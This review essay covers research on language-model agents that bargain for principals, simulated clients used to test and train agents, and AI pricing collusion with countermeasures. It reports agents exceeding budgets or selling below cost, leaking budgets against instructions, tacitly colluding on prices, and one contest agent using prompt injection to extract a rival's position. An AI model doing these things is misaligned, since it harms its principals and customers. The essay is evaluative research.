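Whether 80 is a good result depends on what the hotel and the supplier could have got elsewhere. If neither has anyone else to trade with, it is an even split, and agents that reach it quickly have saved time. But if another supplier would sell the hotel the same soap for 70, a deal at 80 costs the hotel 10 euros. If the first supplier could also have sold its crate to someone else for 90, the deal costs that supplier 10 euros as well. Each agent has then been too lenient with the other at its principal's expense, although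 the conversation may look the same as one that led to a fair compromise.

The cost of waiting matters too. In a well-known model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, a buyer and a seller take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. Write δ_B and δ_S for the buyer's and the seller's discount factors, b for the buyer's share of the surplus when the buyer makes the offer, and s for the seller's share when the seller makes it. Whoever makes the offer leaves the other side just enough that waiting a round would gain it nothing:

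1 − b = δ_S × s

1 − s = δ_B × b

Solving these gives b = (1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_B × δ_S). If both discount factors are 0.9 and the hotel offers first, it gets 53% of the surplus and pays about 79 euros, so a deal at 80 is almost right. If the supplier is in a hurry, with a discount factor of 0.4, the hotel should get 94% and pay 62.50. A deal at 80 would then be poor bargaining by the hotel's agent, even if the hotel has no other supplier. To judge an agent fairly, a researcher therefore has to know both sides' limits, their alternatives and how much each loses from delay.

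### Splitting the difference

Language-model agents seem to settle near the midpoint between their reservation prices even when neither knows the other's. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two agents running on Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over a single item. Each was given only its own reservation price and a prompt that described it as strategic, aggressive and patient. They made a deal about 92% of the time, and the average price differed from the midpoint by at most about 9% of the surplus. In the soap example, that would be a price between 76.50 and 83.50.

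The two agents had mirrored instructions and presumably made concessions at a similar pace, so a price near the middle is not a sign of soft bargaining. The theory also puts the price there when both sides are equally patient. It is more worrying that in earlier versions of the experiment, agents sometimes treated their minimum acceptable price as a target and compromised on it. Deng and colleagues largely stopped this by repeating in the prompt that the limit was absolute.

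To distinguish good bargaining from a habit of meeting halfway, researchers need cases in which the right answer is far from the middle, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* includes some. A buyer and a seller negotiate how many units to trade and the total payment. Each unit costs the seller 30 and retails for 60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand for about 80 units or about 40. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and each agent's prompt includes both discount factors. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 such negotiations.

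The table shows the two settings from the study's main experiment in which the bargainers' patience differed most. Each model bargained with a copy of itself. The last two columns apply the same shares to the crate of soap.

| More patient side | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share with agents | Soap price in theory | Soap price with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 13% | 40.2% | 95 | 84 |
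| Buyer | 91% | 70.9% | 64 | 72 |

The agents responded to patience in the right direction, but the side in the stronger position got much less than it should have. But a human negotiator might not have done better. Albayaydh and Zhao note in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) that people in experiments often turn down low offers that in theory they should accept, and that language models tend to do so too.

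The agents also took longer to agree than in the theoretical equilibrium, averaging 2.98 rounds instead of 1.25. By the discount factors in the prompts, which set how patient each agent should be, about a third of the surplus was lost, mostly through this delay. A real firm would lose far less, because a round between two agents takes seconds. The discount factor in a prompt is a bargaining instruction, so a firm can tell its agent to act patiently even if it needs the goods tomorrow. The study finds that choosing the discount factor well raises the firm's payoff, though the best choice depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling.

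Within the GPT-5 family, the stronger model bargained harder. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned only $680 selling to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also held out for about 0.4 rounds longer. Strength did not reliably predict results when models from different companies bargained. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's largest model in the study, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google.

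### Deals outside the principal's limits

An agent that agrees too readily may accept a deal its principal has forbidden. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with real consumer products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price. The seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Under their prompts, the agents had to refuse any deal above the budget or below cost.

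For each product, the budget took five values, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. With the lowest budget, no price could satisfy both sides, so every deal broke at least one principal's limit. Nine models played both roles against each other and against themselves, in conversations of up to 30 rounds. The table shows how often each model broke its principal's limit, as a percentage of cases across all budgets.

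| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |

Buyers went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price, so the overall figures understate the risk for a customer with little money. But the models tested date from early 2025 or before. In the supply-chain study, the weakest model from each company accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations overall, while the three strongest never did. A firm can also prevent such deals without a better model by having ordinary software check every price before the agent accepts it.

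Checking only that a price is within budget would not catch an agent that overpays. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some buyers paid more than the retail price when they had money to spare. In conversations that the researchers read, the seller often asked for the budget early on. The buyer's agent revealed it, despite an instruction to avoid doing so, and the seller then quoted a price close to it.

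Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budget levels with the largest and smallest discounts. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents that accept the first price within their budget. Part of the gap probably comes from the experiment's setup, because an agent with a budget below the retail price needs a discount to make a permitted deal. Still, a hotel that tells its agent it can spend 100 euros may pay more than one that sets the limit at 85.

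The price also depended on the agents' relative strength. Compared with deals between two DeepSeek-R1 agents, a weaker buyer facing DeepSeek-R1 paid about 1 to 2% more, while a weaker seller facing it got a price that was 9.5% lower on average. The goods cost the seller the same in both cases, so its profit fell by more than 9.5%.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings, unlike the experiments above, in which nobody owned the goods or wanted to buy them. In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting the employees.

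Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the Opus-only markets was real, and 186 deals went ahead in it, totaling just over $4,000. The employees didn't know which market was real until they completed a survey.

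In one sale in an Opus-only market, a seller's agent asked about $75 for a broken folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65. In another version of the market, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The midpoint between two offers depends on where each side starts, so an agent that opens timidly can lose money even if both sides then make equal concessions.

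Across the four markets, 161 items sold at least twice, which let Anthropic compare prices for the same item. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 in deals between two Opus agents, but this larger gap also reflects which items the buyers bought. In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

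Instructions to bargain hard had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named much higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the remaining difference could easily have been due to chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between models, which Anthropic assigned at random, because the employees chose their own instructions and Claude decided from the interviews which ones counted as aggressive.

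Owners with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for other owners, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. A sample this small could easily miss a modest preference for Opus. The employees could compare all four outcomes, so a hotel that sees only its own agent's deals would have even less chance of noticing that its agent was weaker.

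Anthropic's Project Deal did not test whether sellers colluded to keep prices up, and Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The agents traded personal belongings for colleagues, and one participant had asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted coworkers to think he was nice. The price differences between Opus and Haiku point to bad bargaining by the weaker agent, not to collusion.

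### Friendly agents and hard bargainers

A far larger experiment suggests that prompts can matter a good deal. MIT Sloan (2026) describes an international competition in which people wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated with each other in a round-robin tournament. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 286 participants and 182,812 negotiations. The organisers had a language model rate each prompt for warmth and dominance.

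Warm agents reached more deals and generally did better. They thanked the other side, used positive language and often phrased proposals as possibilities rather than demands. Dominant agents got more for themselves when they reached a deal, but created less value for the two sides together. Long conversations were more likely to end without a deal.

The hotel's agent can thank the supplier warmly and still refuse to pay more than 70. An agent can also use tough language and then accept a poor price. Because tone can mislead, a developer who wants to know whether an agent is too soft has to look at its deals.

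The agent that claimed the most for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. The most successful prompt overall told the agent to prepare carefully, for example by setting a price at which to walk away. That agent reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, among the highest rates in the competition, so agents walked away fairly often.

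Warmth may not have caused the better deals, because people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. The final ranking also counted the other side's satisfaction, which gave competitors a reason to avoid ruthless tactics. Project Deal may have found no effect of hard bargaining because its participants gave only brief wishes in an interview, whereas the competitors could design a whole strategy.

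### Middle prices at the principals' expense

The evidence that agents pull prices towards the middle is fairly good, but there are exceptions. When Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself in the supply-chain study, the buyer got 91% of the surplus on average across all the patience settings. The seller's agent conceded far too much, and a general tendency to compromise can't explain such an uneven split.

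It is much less clear that middle prices hurt both principals, because a price only moves money between them unless one of them should have walked away. The supply-chain study set the value of walking away to zero, so any profitable deal was better than none. Its 98.9% deal rate therefore can't show whether agents agree too readily. The impossible budgets used by Zhu and colleagues are a better test, because the agents should always have walked away, and the stronger models usually did.

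Both principals can lose from a compromise if they negotiate over more than one thing. Albayaydh and Zhao had two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. The first agent's principal valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second's the reverse. If the first agent gets a units of A and b units of B, the principals' joint value is

2a + b + (100 − a) + 2 × (100 − b) = 300 + a − b

If each principal gets all of the good it values more, the total value is 400, or 200 each. Splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 150 each, which is 75% of the maximum. Without a set procedure for making offers, agents running on two small Llama models did about as well as even splits, reaching 75% and 76% of the maximum in the deals they made. A formal procedure raised the share to 84% for one model and hardly changed it for the other.

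This is the best evidence here of a compromise that costs both sides money, but it comes from 30 runs per model and setting. Under the experiment's plan, agents without a set procedure are also told to find a division acceptable to both, which encourages an even split. In the supply-chain study, by contrast, the strongest models captured 98.9% of the possible surplus, although the joint gain there depended only on quantity.

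None of these experiments directly tests whether two agents settle on a middle price when both principals could do better elsewhere. A researcher could test this by giving the hotel's agent a firm offer of 70 from another supplier and the first supplier's agent a firm offer of 90 from another customer. If the agents still made a deal at 80, they would be putting agreement ahead of their principals' interests.

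### Several sellers against one buyer

The other worry is that several sellers' agents might refuse to go below the same price when one buyer's agent bargains with each of them. None of these experiments tests this directly either. Most had only one buyer and one seller. Project Deal had many sellers, but they sold mainly one-off items. The double auctions had several sellers, but also several buyers.

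The supply-chain study offers some indirect evidence. With each of the three OpenAI models, sellers kept about 60% of the surplus when the buyer ran on the same model. Two suppliers using such models might therefore resist further discounts at a similar price. But the sellers in the study had no competitors, and a hotel that can threaten to buy elsewhere is in a stronger position. If the suppliers can't see each other's discounts, each also has more to gain from cutting its price.

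Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a buyer might not solve the problem by renting a better agent. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points. If this holds for newer models, a hotel whose suppliers all use a tough model would gain little by upgrading its own model. But GPT-3.5 is very old, and the comparison again involves only one seller at a time.

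A direct test would have the hotel's agent bargain with two suppliers that can both deliver for 60. Suppose both refuse to go below 85. If the price falls when one supplier switches to a different model, a shared habit was probably keeping it high. If it falls when the hotel's agent stops quoting one supplier's offers to the other, the suppliers were probably reacting to each other. The researcher would also need to run a version with a single supplier to measure how much of competition's possible benefit the hotel was losing.

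A buyer can also lose to several sellers that share no price floor, if its agent has weaknesses they can all exploit. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a shopping agent, chose a product from the top half of the list 77% of the time. In another study, shopping agents favoured the first offer so strongly that a quick reply helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as better quality. A hotel whose agent behaved like this might buy from whichever supplier answered first.

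The paper's own simulation has one platform, six sellers and a shopping agent, which is a formula that reproduces biases measured in real language models. The formula gives extra weight to products that rank high, carry a badge, have a manipulative description or look good next to a decoy. The platform can rank products by quality, by the sellers' payments or by both. The platform and the sellers learn by Q-learning over 20,000 rounds.

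Shoppers' surplus, measured as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, fell by 37.1% when the platform and the sellers both learned. It fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned. When only the sellers learned, surplus rose by 9.6%, because sellers of better products had higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions. The two separate effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, less than half the actual loss when both learned.

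Whether the sellers' manipulation helped or hurt shoppers depended on the platform's ranking. In another test, with fixed rankings, it helped shoppers even when payments determined two-thirds of the ranking, and hurt them only when quality had no effect on it. This sharp switch may come from the particular formula used, and a live language model might respond more gradually. The sellers also don't choose their prices, so the simulation shows how they can exploit a buyer's agent but not whether they would keep to a common price when facing one.

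## Simulated clients in testing, training and rehearsal

Before an agent talks to real customers, its developer needs a substitute for them. Suppose the hotel wants an agent to handle booking changes. The developer has a second language model play the guest and gives this simulated client a hidden brief. In the brief, the guest has booked two nights from Thursday, wants to arrive on Friday instead, and will pay a fee of up to 20 euros.

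The agent doesn't see the brief. It has the hotel's rules and the tools to look up and change bookings, and it must find out the rest by asking. Afterwards, a script compares the booking records with the correct result, or a third model reads the conversation and rates it. *Lost in Simulation* describes the scoring in τ-bench, a widely used set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The agent passes only if the final records match the one correct answer and its replies contain all the information the task requires. The script doesn't check whether the client kept to its brief.

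### Four uses

Simulated clients are probably used most often for testing. A hotel that tests its agent on an easy simulated client will overestimate the agent, and guests will get worse service than the hotel expected. A guest may end up with the wrong dates, for example, so the harm need not involve price.

Developers also train agents on simulated clients by reinforcement learning, in which the agent has many conversations and training strengthens the behaviour that led to high scores. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) cites one such method, MUA-RL, from 2025. In training, an easy client changes the agent's behaviour as well as its score, which can harm every customer the agent later serves.

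People can also rehearse with a simulated client. The hotel's purchasing manager might practise on a model that plays the soap supplier. If the model gives in too soon, she may go into the real meeting overconfident and get a worse deal for the hotel.

Researchers and regulators use language models to simulate whole markets and predict how firms or customers would behave, for example under a new rule. The simulated purchases aren't real, but a wrong forecast can lead to a rule that harms the public.

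### How a test becomes too easy

If the agent and the simulated customer are copies of one model, they may share assumptions that a real customer doesn't. For example, a guest who asks to come "a day later" could mean a shorter stay or the same stay moved by a day. Both copies would probably interpret the phrase the same way, so the agent could pass the test without asking which she meant.

It is plausible that agents score higher when the simulated client runs on the same model, but there is little evidence for it. In *Lost in Simulation*, an agent running on GPT-4o passed 67.8% of the retail tasks when the client also ran on GPT-4o, and 75.9% when the client ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A shared model therefore can't be the main reason for high scores in that test. Results did vary least when both ran on GPT-4o, but this was measured over only three runs.

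Clients that reveal too much are better documented. Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the client in 375 tasks from telecoms, airlines, retail and banking. They told every client to reveal each piece of information only when the agent asked for it. Another model checked each conversation against an average of 5.7 criteria drawn from the client's instructions, and failed the client if it breached any of them.

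The agent's average score ranged from 64% to 80% depending on who played the client, and in 24.4% of its successes the client had broken its instructions. The most common breach was volunteering information. One client gave its name and phone number before the agent asked for either. Another said it was turning off its phone's airplane mode but never did, and the agent still passed.

When the simulated client volunteered information, the agent's success rate was only about 4 percentage points lower on average, and the effect went in both directions across models and types of task. But in successful conversations with such clients, the agent used its tools about one fewer time on average and asked fewer questions. A developer who looks only at the score would therefore miss that the client had made the agent's job easier.

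Clients that broke their instructions did not always make the test easier. The agent's average score was highest with the most faithful client, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and lowest with the least faithful, GPT-5.4-mini. When a client gave up its goal or stopped too early, the agent's success rate was about 51 percentage points lower. The estimate of how often clients break their instructions is rough, because Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and applied them. In the telecoms tasks, where Jain and Sandhu could check the client's actions directly, they found 54 conversations in which the client had skipped a required action, and 23 of these had passed every criterion.

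Rewarding a simulated client for finishing could also make it too agreeable. In an ordinary test, the client gets no reward, but its general training to be helpful may have a similar effect. In a simulated negotiation, both sides usually score zero if they fail to agree, so both can gain by settling quickly.

### Scores with simulated and real customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared human and simulated clients, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. GPT-5.2 passed 63.6% of the tasks with human clients and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, and most general-purpose models in the client's role gave it a higher score than people did. When GPT-4o played the client, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

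The pass mark is a poor guide to whether customers were satisfied. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that the script had failed as successes, and 33% of those it had passed as failures or only partial successes. The gap of up to 14 points therefore shows that simulated clients lead to the expected database entry more often, which is weaker evidence about how many real customers would get what they wanted.

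*Lost in Simulation* compared results at different levels of difficulty. The researchers ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and client, then chose three tasks for each possible result, from no successes to five. People in four countries then played the customer in these 18 tasks. If sᵢ is the agent's success rate with the simulated client at difficulty level i, hᵢ its success rate with people, and wᵢ the share of human conversations at that level, then

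calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of its runs with the simulated client, it succeeded with only 39% of people. But on tasks where it had failed all five runs with the simulated client, it succeeded with 31% of people. Chance may explain part of the second result. An agent that solves a task one time in five on average has about a one in three chance of failing all five runs, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked.

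These errors partly cancel out when averaged across the six levels. The agent's average success rate was 50% with the simulated client, by design, 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that checked its simulator only against the white speakers could conclude that the average was accurate and still overestimate the agent's success with the Black speakers by more than 10 percentage points.

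The simulated client can also lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated clients and 45 with people. They blamed the agent in 49% of the simulated conversations but only 24% of the human ones, where the customer was more often at fault. Some of the customers' mistakes may come from the experiment itself, because somebody paid to return an imaginary lamp can misread instructions that a real customer wouldn't need.

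These problems are better described as an unrealistic simulator than as collusion, because the simulated client doesn't learn during the test and gains nothing when the agent passes. The remedy is to make the client more realistic, since there is no arrangement between the two models to break up.

### Training against a simulated client

Developers faced this problem before large language models. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side valued the items differently, could earn at most 10 points, and got nothing if the two failed to agree. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One copy then practised negotiating with another, using reinforcement learning.

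Lewis and colleagues let only the first copy learn from this practice because, when they updated both, the two drifted away from human language. The copies earned points for a good division, which gave neither a reason to remain understandable to people. After every four updates, Lewis and colleagues also trained the learning copy on the human conversations again.

The fixed partner was also flawed, because networks that only imitated people compromised too readily. The table shows each agent's average score, counting failed negotiations as zero. The agents that planned ahead simulated how the conversation might continue before choosing a message.

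| Agent | Score against the simulated partner | Deals | Score against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 88% | 4.7 | 77% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 90% | 4.3 | 67% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 93% | 5.2 | 72% |
| With both | 8.3 | 94% | 4.6 | 57% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score against the simulated partner from 5.4 to 7.1 but lowered its score against people from 4.7 to 4.3. The agent got slightly more from each deal it made with people but made fewer deals. It had apparently learned to hold out because the simulated partner would give in, whereas people more often refused. Planning without reinforcement learning did improve the agent's results with people, so a gain in simulation sometimes carries over.

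If both sides learned, they could also adapt to each other. Suppose the hotel trains its booking agent and the simulated guest together and rewards both whenever a conversation ends in a completed booking. The guest happens to accept the first date offered, and both earn the reward, so it becomes more likely to do the same again. The agent then learns that it can skip its questions, and the guest learns to put everything in its opening message. Eventually they finish in two turns with a perfect score, but the agent can no longer help a guest who is unsure what she wants.

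This account is an inference. Jain and Sandhu did not train any agents, and they propose an experiment comparing agents trained with faithful and unfaithful clients as future work. Lewis and colleagues saw the agents' language drift, which is direct evidence that two learning agents can change together in an unwanted way, but they didn't report whether the pair also found it easier to agree.

*NegotiationGym* (Mangla, Hokamp and colleagues, 2025) tested a milder form of joint adaptation. A buyer and a seller, both running on GPT-4o, haggled over a laptop 20 times in each version of the experiment. After each negotiation, a language model acting as a coach could add a sentence of advice to one or both agents' prompts. With a limit of 20 turns, every negotiation ended in a deal. With a limit of ten, some failed in every version, but the fewest failed when both agents were coached.

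Mangla and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to close deals quickly as a by-product, since they didn't know about the limit. But after a failed negotiation, the coach's instructions were to focus on reaching a good deal faster next time. The extra deals did no obvious harm, because the buyer's budget was always at least $50 above the seller's minimum and a deal could therefore benefit both principals. The researchers would have had to pair the agents with new partners to find out whether the original pairs had adapted to each other.

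The same check would work for the hotel. After joint training, the developer could test the agent with a copy of the simulated guest saved before training began, and with people. If the agent does badly with both, it has probably adapted to its training partner. If it does well with the saved copy but badly with people, as in the experiment by Lewis and colleagues, the simulated guest was unrealistic from the start.

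The term "collusion" fits best when the agent and the simulated client are trained together. Each adjusts to the other without any agreement, and outsiders are harmed, as with tacit collusion between sellers. But the agent and the client don't compete with each other, so the term applies only in the wider sense of unwanted cooperation between AI systems. If only the agent learns, it is exploiting a weak partner. Tran and Yu's small pricing model similarly learned to charge high prices against a rival that always copied it.

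### Practising a negotiation

Someone rehearsing a negotiation needs a partner that concedes about as often as people do, and a model that negotiates skilfully may not. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) distinguishes a solver, which looks for the best move, from a sampler, which reproduces the range of things people might plausibly do. To test models as samplers, Andric had five agents negotiate a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority decided anything left open.

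Without structured private notes on the negotiation, the agents almost never agreed, and 314 of 315 runs ended with the authority deciding. Turning on the models' reasoning made no difference. When the agents wrote themselves short notes on concessions and open issues, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement. The two-party haggling in earlier experiments nearly always produced a deal, so whether simulated negotiators are too soft or too stubborn seems to depend on the set-up.

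A developer could easily miss this failure. In a scenario about electricity cuts, agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning softened their positions in 93% of runs, and no two runs followed the same path, so a few transcripts would probably look convincing. But none of the 15 runs ended in agreement. The failure was easier to notice in GPT-5.2 with reasoning because that model made a counter-offer on every turn of every run.

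Agreement was possible, since simple programs that conceded more as the deadline approached reached it in 14 of 15 runs. But the agents faced no penalty for holding out. Andric also did not have people negotiate the same cases, so we don't know how often people would have agreed. Andric cites research in which real American negotiations of this kind reached full consensus about a third of the time.

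A manager who practised on such agents might learn that concessions never work. Practising on a partner as soft as the one Lewis and colleagues used might instead teach her that firmness always works. Both are guesses, because Andric's study had no human trainees and the coach in NegotiationGym advised only other agents.

One alternative is a scripted partner whose limits the tester knows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built one for testing agents that bargain over a price. The script has a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance. In some cases no deal can suit both sides, so the agent should walk away. In the others, Zhang and colleagues split the agent's result into two parts:

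share of surplus won = share of negotiations that end in a deal × average share won in those deals

An agent that always reaches a deal but wins only 30% of the surplus scores 0.30, while one that reaches a deal 90% of the time and wins half the surplus in those deals scores 0.45. The strongest of the 13 models tested closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much of the surplus they won, so a test that counted only deals would have rated them about the same. The script can't become more lenient through repeated dealings with an agent, but it is only as realistic as its assumptions about how people bargain.

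### Simulated markets for research and regulation

A mistake by a language model in a simulated market counts against the simulation if the model is standing in for a person, but is a useful finding if the model is the agent that a firm would use.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* simulates an online market in which GPT-4o plays both buyers and sellers, and only the sellers know the quality of the goods. Sellers misdescribed goods when they risked only bad ratings, and did so less when a false claim could cost them a deposit. The paper partly checks its simulation against an earlier experiment with human buyers, which found the same pattern. The sellers in that experiment were also language models, so the comparison can't show that human sellers would behave this way.

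Neves and Bussmann propose simulated markets as a tool for competition authorities, which could use them to look for conditions that favour collusion. In their price duopoly, two language models set prices for 400 rounds, and a formula takes the place of the customers:

quantity sold by firm 1 = 1400 − 200p₁ + 100p₂

Each unit costs 2. Since the customers are a formula, they can't be too lenient. Any lack of realism comes from the sellers.

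The language of the prompt seemed to affect how much Gemini's prices varied. With neutral instructions and no communication, they varied more than twice as much in English as in Portuguese. A regulator studying human shopkeepers would have no reason to expect translating the instructions to make such a difference, but it could be important if the shops actually used Gemini.

One Sabiá-3 seller charged a median of 8.90 and earned roughly 2,200 per round. It could have earned about 3,600 against the same rival by charging 6.25, according to the demand formula, so the high price was a costly mistake. Neves and Bussmann suggest that the model may have misjudged how customers respond to prices. An authority that saw only the high price might suspect collusion.

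The paper also concludes that prices above the competitive level emerged in every scenario, but when Gemini's agents could talk in Portuguese, both median prices were below the competitive price of 6. A basic run with Gemini cost about 18 cents, so an authority could repeat it a hundred times in each language for less than 40 dollars to test whether the difference between English and Portuguese was more than chance.

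## Experiments with countermeasures

A company that doesn't want its agents to collude can tell them not to. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared such a ban with a system of monitoring and fines. They used the market in which Lin and colleagues had found that agents divide two products between them.

### A written ban and a system of fines

Each of the two firms again has its own product that it makes for 40 a unit instead of 50. The agents' goal is to maximise long-run profit, and they see the last 30 rounds. The first condition has no other rules. In the second, the prompt includes a ban on coordinating output, dividing the market or holding back production, and a note that someone may be monitoring the firms. Firms that ignore the ban face no penalty.

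In the third condition, a public file lists every status a firm can have, from good standing to suspension, and the rules for moving between them. An ordinary program checks the firms' quantities for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. A suspect firm first gets a warning. If the signs persist, it pays 35% of a round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, and in the worst case it must leave the market for a few rounds. Firms can work their way back to good standing. Both agents read both firms' status before each decision.

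The fines should deter collusion if

chance of a fine × size of the fine ≥ extra profit from colluding

Dividing the products raises each firm's profit by 356 a round, to 1,800. The lowest fine on that profit is 630, so a firm that expects to pay it at least 57% of the time should compete. The written ban carries no fine, so a firm loses nothing by colluding.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score depends on how much more each firm specialises, and how much more one firm dominates each product, than under competition. Competing firms would already devote 64% of their output to the product they make more cheaply. On specialisation alone, a run scores 2 once a firm devotes more than about 67% of its output to that product, 3 at about 74% and 4 at about 84%.

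The researchers paired each of three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with itself and with the other two. Each of the six pairings had 15 runs per condition, so each condition had 90 runs. In the table, the concentration index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 1 if a single firm makes the product.

| Measure | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
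|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| More specialised firm's output in its main product (64% under competition) | 82% | 81% | 67% |
| Concentration index (0.54 under competition) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Firms' total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Monitoring and fines lowered the collusion score by 1.28 standard deviations, concentration by 1.05 and specialisation by 1.51 compared with no rules, and by 1.21, 0.92 and 1.50 respectively compared with the ban. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect. All six pairings improved on all three measures.

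The ban had no consistent effect. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that a ban without consequences doesn't restrain an agent that has a profit goal. The wording may also have weakened the ban, because the same notice included an instruction for each agent to choose the quantities that maximise its own firm's profit. Since nobody corrected it, an agent that made mostly its cheaper product might have believed that it was complying.

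Agents in the third condition received notices that told them when they were under suspicion and advised them to diversify their production. This feedback may explain part of the improvement. A version with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines contributed. The threat of fines was not enough by itself in 81 of the 90 runs, which led to at least one warning or penalty. In total there were 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

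It is less certain that customers benefited. The collusion score and the program that imposes the fines both check only who makes what, so an agent could lower its score and avoid fines without lowering its prices. The firms' profits don't show whether customers benefited either. Without rules, the two firms together earned about as much per run as competing firms would earn in 28 rounds, so in any longer run they did worse than competitors would have. Some of the fall in profit under the third condition comes from the fines themselves, and a firm that diversifies to avoid a fine makes goods at a cost of 50 that its rival could make for 40.

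### Hidden penalties and a random competitor

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three countermeasures in the pricing game that Fish and colleagues used, with the same prompt wordings about profit and undercutting. The first was a sentence in the prompt warning that a regulator monitors the market and may penalise sustained high prices. The second was a penalty that the agents didn't know about. The third was an extra seller that set its prices at random.

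All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, and each wording had seven runs per countermeasure. The table shows average prices over the last 50 of 300 periods. The competitive price is 1.47 in the first three rows and 1.39 in the last, which has a third seller.

| Countermeasure | Price, profit wording | Collusion index | Price, undercutting wording | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
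| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 0.24 | 1.45 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 1.43 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 1.29 | −0.57 |

With the undercutting wording, this model priced below the competitive level even without a countermeasure. It overcharged only with the profit wording. The warning cut that overcharge by more than half, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of the seven runs.

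The hidden penalty works like damages for overcharged customers:

profit shown to the agent = actual profit − φ × X

X is a running total that shrinks by 10% each period and grows by 15% of the seller's new overcharge. The chance of detection, φ, is 0.02 near the competitive price and reaches 0.66 if both sellers stay at the monopoly price for 25 periods.

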